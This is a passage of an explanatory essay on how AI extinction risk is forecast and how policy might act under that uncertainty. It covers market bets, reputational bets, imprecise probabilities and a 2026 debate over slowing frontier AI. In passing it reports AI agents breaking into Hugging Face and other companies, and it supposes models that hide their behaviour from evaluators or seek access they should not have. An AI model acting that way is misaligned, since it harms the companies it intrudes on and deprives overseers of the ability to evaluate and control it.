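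People who think the market is wrong can bet against it. Chow and his colleagues suggested betting that long-term rates would rise, and noted that Christiano had written publicly about doing so. The bond fund they used as an example loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a rise of 1.4 points would cut its price by about 28%. Anyone who bet against such bonds at the end of 2022 and waited until August 2026 probably did well, even if rates rose for reasons unrelated to AI. Their profit, like Simon's check, would not show that they had been right about why rates rose.

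### What companies' spending shows

Strange Loop Canon describes two common answers that people who worry about AI give when asked why they don't bet on it. Some say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Others say markets can't predict an event of this kind. The first answer confuses two beliefs, because Nvidia's shares pay off if companies buy lots of chips, whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous or transformative.

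The spending of the companies that buy the chips is just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centers. Suppose that each dollar returns 80 cents if AI turns out to be an ordinary useful technology and $10 if it transforms the economy. The spending breaks even when

0.8(1 − p) + 10p = 1,

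which makes p about 2%. A company that gave transformative AI a 3% chance and one that gave it 60% could therefore both decide to build. If ordinary AI products return $1.10 for each dollar, the company should build even if it thinks transformation is impossible. It might also accept a loss on its data centers to stop a rival from taking its existing customers.

Andrews and Farboodi summarize a paper in which Wachter and Wachter use a model to combine the companies' spending with industry forecasts. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the spending and forecasts together imply high expected growth with a lot of uncertainty. This may be compatible with modest interest rates, since expected growth raises rates while uncertainty lowers them. The companies and the people who buy government bonds may also disagree about future growth. Because the paper's conclusion relies partly on the industry's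 own forecasts, it is not independent evidence that those forecasts are sensible.

The spending is even weaker evidence about the fear of catastrophe, since an executive who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone could still find the investment profitable on paper. Chow and his colleagues would like markets in securities that pay more when the economy grows faster. These would show investors' growth expectations more directly than spending on data centers does, but they could not pay out after human extinction either.

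### Staking a reputation

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought bet their reputations on the results of research they design together. They have in mind the dispute between skeptics, who think long-range forecasting is futile, and "meliorists", who think some people can do it a little. Each side can explain away almost any result. Skeptics attribute experts' successes to easy questions, and meliorists blame experts' failures on haste.

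Under the proposal, each side must first be able to state the other side's arguments to the other side's satisfaction. The two sides then agree on a study, limit the excuses they may make afterwards, and say in advance how likely they think each result is. In one example, skeptics give a 10% chance that expertise will improve forecasts of events more than 25 years away by more than a certain amount, and meliorists give 50%. If it does, someone who thought the two schools equally likely to be right should now give the meliorists a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If it doesn't, they should give the skeptics 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

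Independent reviewers would score each school, marking it down for dismissing awkward results and up for offering new predictions that could turn out false. A school would fail if it broke its promise to change its mind and gave no testable reason. Each school would nominate hard but fair questions for the other, so that neither could choose only convenient ones.

Tetlock and his colleagues also want forecasters to explain their reasoning and criticize each other's. They imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it will very probably survive and very probably not get the bomb. North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so each was right about one step and badly wrong about the other. A bet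 on the outcome would have given them the same score, and neither would have learned which part of their reasoning to fix. If they had compared their reasons in 1997, each might have corrected the other's mistake.

Criticism of this kind would suit arguments about AI, which also have many steps. But neither it nor a reputational bet can remove the long wait for evidence about the distant future. Even the answer to one of the best questions that Rosenberg and her colleagues found for 2030 would barely narrow the gap between the worried participants and the skeptics. Members of a school of thought can bet its reputation on such questions and lose several times before they have much reason to change their minds about 2100.

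## Acting when the forecast is in doubt

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI development before they know which forecasts are right, and either choice could turn out badly. Some people treat this uncertainty as a reason to continue development, and others as a reason to restrict it.

### Taking the plunge

Cowen made the case for going ahead in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He points out that nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what printing would lead to, and he thinks nobody can foresee where AI will lead either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific future unlikely. Human extinction is one of those futures, so he is not impressed that it belongs on the list. He also distrusts long arguments for catastrophe. It is easier to describe everything blowing up than to describe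 how a changed world would hold together, so he thinks people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism. (Deutsch has a similar suspicion.)

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that we can't stay on the ground. Americans have had decades of physical safety without radical technological change, but he thinks this period is ending whatever they decide about AI, so they may as well get its benefits. He adds that America is ahead, that waiting could mean a "more Chinese" version of the problem, and that no international agreement is available.

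The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander considers three better arguments that Cowen might have in mind. The first is that inventions have never killed everyone, so the base rate is very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and Alexander can answer the list of harmless inventions with a list of early human species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. Anyone could lower that figure further by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. The third is that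 we should treat an unproven danger as if it had no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

His point about counting outcomes is the most damaging to Cowen's argument. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely specific futures, and everyone dies in 200 of them. Each future has a 0.1% chance, but the chance of extinction is 20%. So even if Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely, that doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

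Alexander's own rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. If someone is totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich, or do neither, the rule gives each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. Giving each outcome a third avoids this, but the probability of extinction then depends on how many outcomes somebody thought of, which was also the problem with the stories about aliens. Alexander's estimate of 33% comes from thinking about the question at length, not from the rule.

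He also never addresses Cowen's claim that we can't stay on the ground, which is the best part of Cowen's case. Someone who must take one of two planes and knows nothing about either has no reason to prefer one. This argument doesn't depend on either plane being safe, so it isn't an example of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

But even if society can't stand still, it can move more slowly and check AI for dangers before adopting it. Cowen also makes forecasts of his own, since he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm and to prolong American power. If nobody can foresee the effects of radical technologies, he can't foresee these either. His agnosticism supports only the weaker conclusion that ignorance about AI is not enough by itself to justify stopping, which is not a reason to rush ahead.

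### Can a guess justify a law?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use similar doubts to draw a conclusion about what governments may do. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past cases, a theory, or judgment. They reject past cases because they think extinction by AI has no reference class.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. The nearest thing is the comparison between computers and brains, which rests on much less certain assumptions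 and doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might come up with, such as an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

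They suspect that the numbers are also too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score may also raise forecasts, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.1% and 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%. But 5% is also the right answer for someone who finds the two figures equally plausible, which weakens this last point.

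The practical worry is that officials might act on such numbers. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the free release of AI models would owe the companies it hurt a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can be useful in policy.

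Forecasters have replied that people who avoid numbers are still guessing, only less openly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but a risk that one person considers negligible may seem urgent to another. Numbers also let people follow changes of opinion. In December 2021, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before Russia invaded on 24 February. During that rise, newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

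The complaint about vague words is fair, but the Ukrainian example is weaker evidence, because the forecasters were watching an army gather and learned the outcome within eleven weeks. It shows that a crowd can usefully estimate the probability of an approaching war, but not that anyone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 10% one.

A reader of the essay raised a more serious problem by asking whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they have no reference class for it either. They could instead argue that restrictions have definite drawbacks and unproven benefits, so the people who want them must prove their case. That argument would be consistent, but it would rest on a principle about liberty,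 and their opponents could invoke a similar one. A government that lets a company build a dangerous system exposes everyone to it because it believes the system is safe enough, and reasonable people can also reject that belief.

### Ranges in place of numbers

Giving a range of probabilities is a compromise between inventing a number and refusing to give one. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly, because nobody could have grounds for the last few digits. Anyone who agrees already accepts that beliefs can be too precise, and only has to decide how much precision the evidence supports.

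In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that it can be indeterminate whether one event is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. This is different from being very unsure. Ord's timelines for transformative AI are very broad, but they still have a single median, 2038. Someone with an imprecise credence might say that any median from 2032 to 2045 is reasonable and refuse to choose among them.

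DiGiovanni thinks some estimates are better than others. He says he trusts his impression that 2060 is too late as a median date for AGI, because AI is progressing so fast. But if he were choosing between 40 and 50 for a figure in a model and had no reason to prefer either, he would keep the whole range from 40 to 50.

Superforecasters routinely rely on intuitive estimates and have excellent records. DiGiovanni answers this objection by arguing that intuition is only as reliable as whatever trained it. A superforecaster who gives a party a 65% chance of winning an election has made many similar forecasts and learned how they turned out. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence. The records show that some people can be fairly precise about some subjects, but not how far that skill extends. This fits the tournament's results, in which accuracy about 2025 had almost no correlation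 with people's estimates of the risks by 2100.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would assign a single probability to every claim. Arguments like his depend on a series of bets. Suppose someone's credence in a claim is a range, from 10% to 80%, and they are offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, so it is worth taking if the probability is below 60%. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 40%. Each bet is unfavorable at some probabilities in the range, so this person might refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one, since every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

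This shows that someone with a range should consider connected choices together, which makes it easy to accept both bets, but it does not show that the evidence favors any particular number. A better objection is that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. Someone who can't explain why he says 3% and not 4% will also struggle to explain why his range stops at 20% and not 25%, so he should distrust any decision that would change if the ends moved slightly.

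### One costly measure and one cheap one

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the skeptics' final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Suppose a government accepts any probability in that range as plausible and is considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is p, the measure saves an expected 0.1 × p of everything at stake.

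| | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by removing a tenth of the risk | 0.012% | 2% |
| Net result if the measure costs 1% | Loses 0.988% | Gains 1% |
| Net result if the measure costs 0.01% | Gains 0.002% | Gains 1.99% |

A choice is robust if it beats the alternatives at every probability in the range. Adopting the cheap measure is robust, so the skeptics and the worried group can both support it without settling their argument. The costly measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%, so neither adopting it nor rejecting it is robust, and the government has to decide on some other basis.

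A government could prepare for the worst. At the top of the range, the expected loss is 20% without the measure and 18% + 1% = 19% with it, so a cautious government would adopt the measure. But this rule considers only the highest estimate, so even excellent evidence for the skeptics' 0.12% would make no difference unless the worried group changed its mind.

The government could instead choose the option whose largest possible mistake is smaller. Rejecting the measure would be a mistake of at most 1%, and adopting it a mistake of at most 0.988%, so this rule narrowly favors adopting it. If the measure cost 1.01%, the same rule would favor rejecting it.

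Averaging the two estimates is no more reliable. Their simple average is 10.06%, which makes the measure barely worthwhile. Averaging their log odds instead gives 1.7%, and at that probability the measure loses 0.83%. Any of these rules will produce a decision, but the decision depends mostly on the rule and hardly at all on evidence about AI.

Even the case for the cheap measure depends on the range of risk estimates. The measure breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, just below the skeptics' median, so a skeptic who said 0.05% would oppose it. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter standard, a measure must have other benefits in case the risk is negligible, since reducing a negligible risk saves almost nothing. Better computer security at AI companies might meet that standard because it also keeps out ordinary thieves. The reader who commented on their essay would add that a policy should also work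 well if the risk is high, in which case security alone might be far too little.

The example also assumes that the government knows what the measure does. But the measure might instead increase the risk by a tenth, perhaps by driving research to countries with fewer rules. If the risk is 20%, the cheap measure could then gain 1.99% or lose 2.01%, so it would no longer be robust. DiGiovanni warns that we may be clueless in this way about how our decisions affect the long-term future. If he is right, very few measures aimed at the distant future are robust, and doing nothing isn't robust either.

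### The dispute over pacing AI

These questions became urgent in 2026. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though no formal agreement was in force. By then, employees of AI companies had published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", where the frontier means the most capable models. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter asked people to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, but did not call for an immediate one.

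Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that badly behaved agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

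*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it, so if new generations of models arrive too quickly, the work needed to make the next one safe won't be finished.

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on the disputed probability. Suppose a century of benefits from AI is at stake, so that a year's delay would lose about 1% of it. (The loss can include lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.) If the year removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. If it removes half, the threshold is 2%. Both thresholds fall between the skeptics' estimate and the worried group's, so a year's delay is not a robust choice. A shorter delay can be harder to justify. Six weeks would lose only about 0.12% of the century, but if it removes just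 a hundredth of the risk, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 12%.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump did not. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins, and *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that he called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sided with Trump. Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom and George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike were also skeptical of Amodei's call. Kurtz argued that models capable of dangerous behavior were already available, so the security problem would remain even if development slowed. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but not limits negotiated by the leading AI companies,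 writing that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good criticism of people who quote a single probability without saying what they assume about safety work. But Amodei also claims that the right choices can make the risks very small, which is a forecast. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it.

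Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. By his figures, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up only part of the lead, but a year's delay might use up all of it.

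Both Anthropic and OpenAI now favor limits that depend on what a model can do. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei wants a law to block models that reach certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. A government agency would set the levels. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build better ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capping how far AI may surpass people and raising the cap as safety methods improve.

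The positions require very different beliefs about the future.

| Position | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|
| Trump's refusal to slow down | Leadership in AI will decide who wins, and catastrophe is not a serious danger |
| Amodei's call for an extra year or two | Models will soon be dangerous, and more time would make them much safer |
| Limits that depend on ability | Models above the limit would be dangerous without better safeguards |
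| The employees' call to prepare | A slowdown might be needed |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Companies may miss or hide problems with their models |

Trump's position requires at least as much confidence about the future as Amodei's. An agnostic like Cowen could oppose a slowdown, but he couldn't call catastrophe a hoax. Part of Amodei's forecast is unusually easy to check, because by September 2027 people will know whether agents have done damage on the scale he described. Nobody will be able to check his claim about the extra year so directly, because people will see only what happens with the extra year or what happens without it.

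Limits that depend on a model's abilities don't require anyone to predict a date. If dangerous models are thirty years away, the limits will impose little burden until then. But someone still has to choose the level of ability that triggers the limits and find a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently.

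Outside evaluation has the widest support. Amodei and Altman have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, Musk wants rivals to review each other's models, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body to test them. In August, Trump's White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release. The case for evaluation doesn't depend on a view about extinction, because AI agents have already broken into companies that had nothing to do with their tests. Another such measure is the national policy on nucleic acid screening, which thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. Checking orders for synthetic DNA would be useful even if AI posed no danger, since people can order dangerous sequences without its help.

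Evaluators could also judge how much a delay like Anthropic's slows development, if companies gave them enough access. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. That same autumn, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Faster progress and a later starting date are compatible, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay has slowed anything. thezvi thinks that companies have so far not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

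In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Amodei says that people looking for evidence of danger must be honest enough to find evidence of safety too. Evaluators who meet that standard might find nothing alarming for years, which would strengthen the case against expensive restrictions. If they find a model that hides its behavior or seeks access it shouldn't have, a government will have to decide how long to hold it back and how much to give up by doing so. Cheap measures won't be enough then, and officials will need to judge how likely the worst outcome is.
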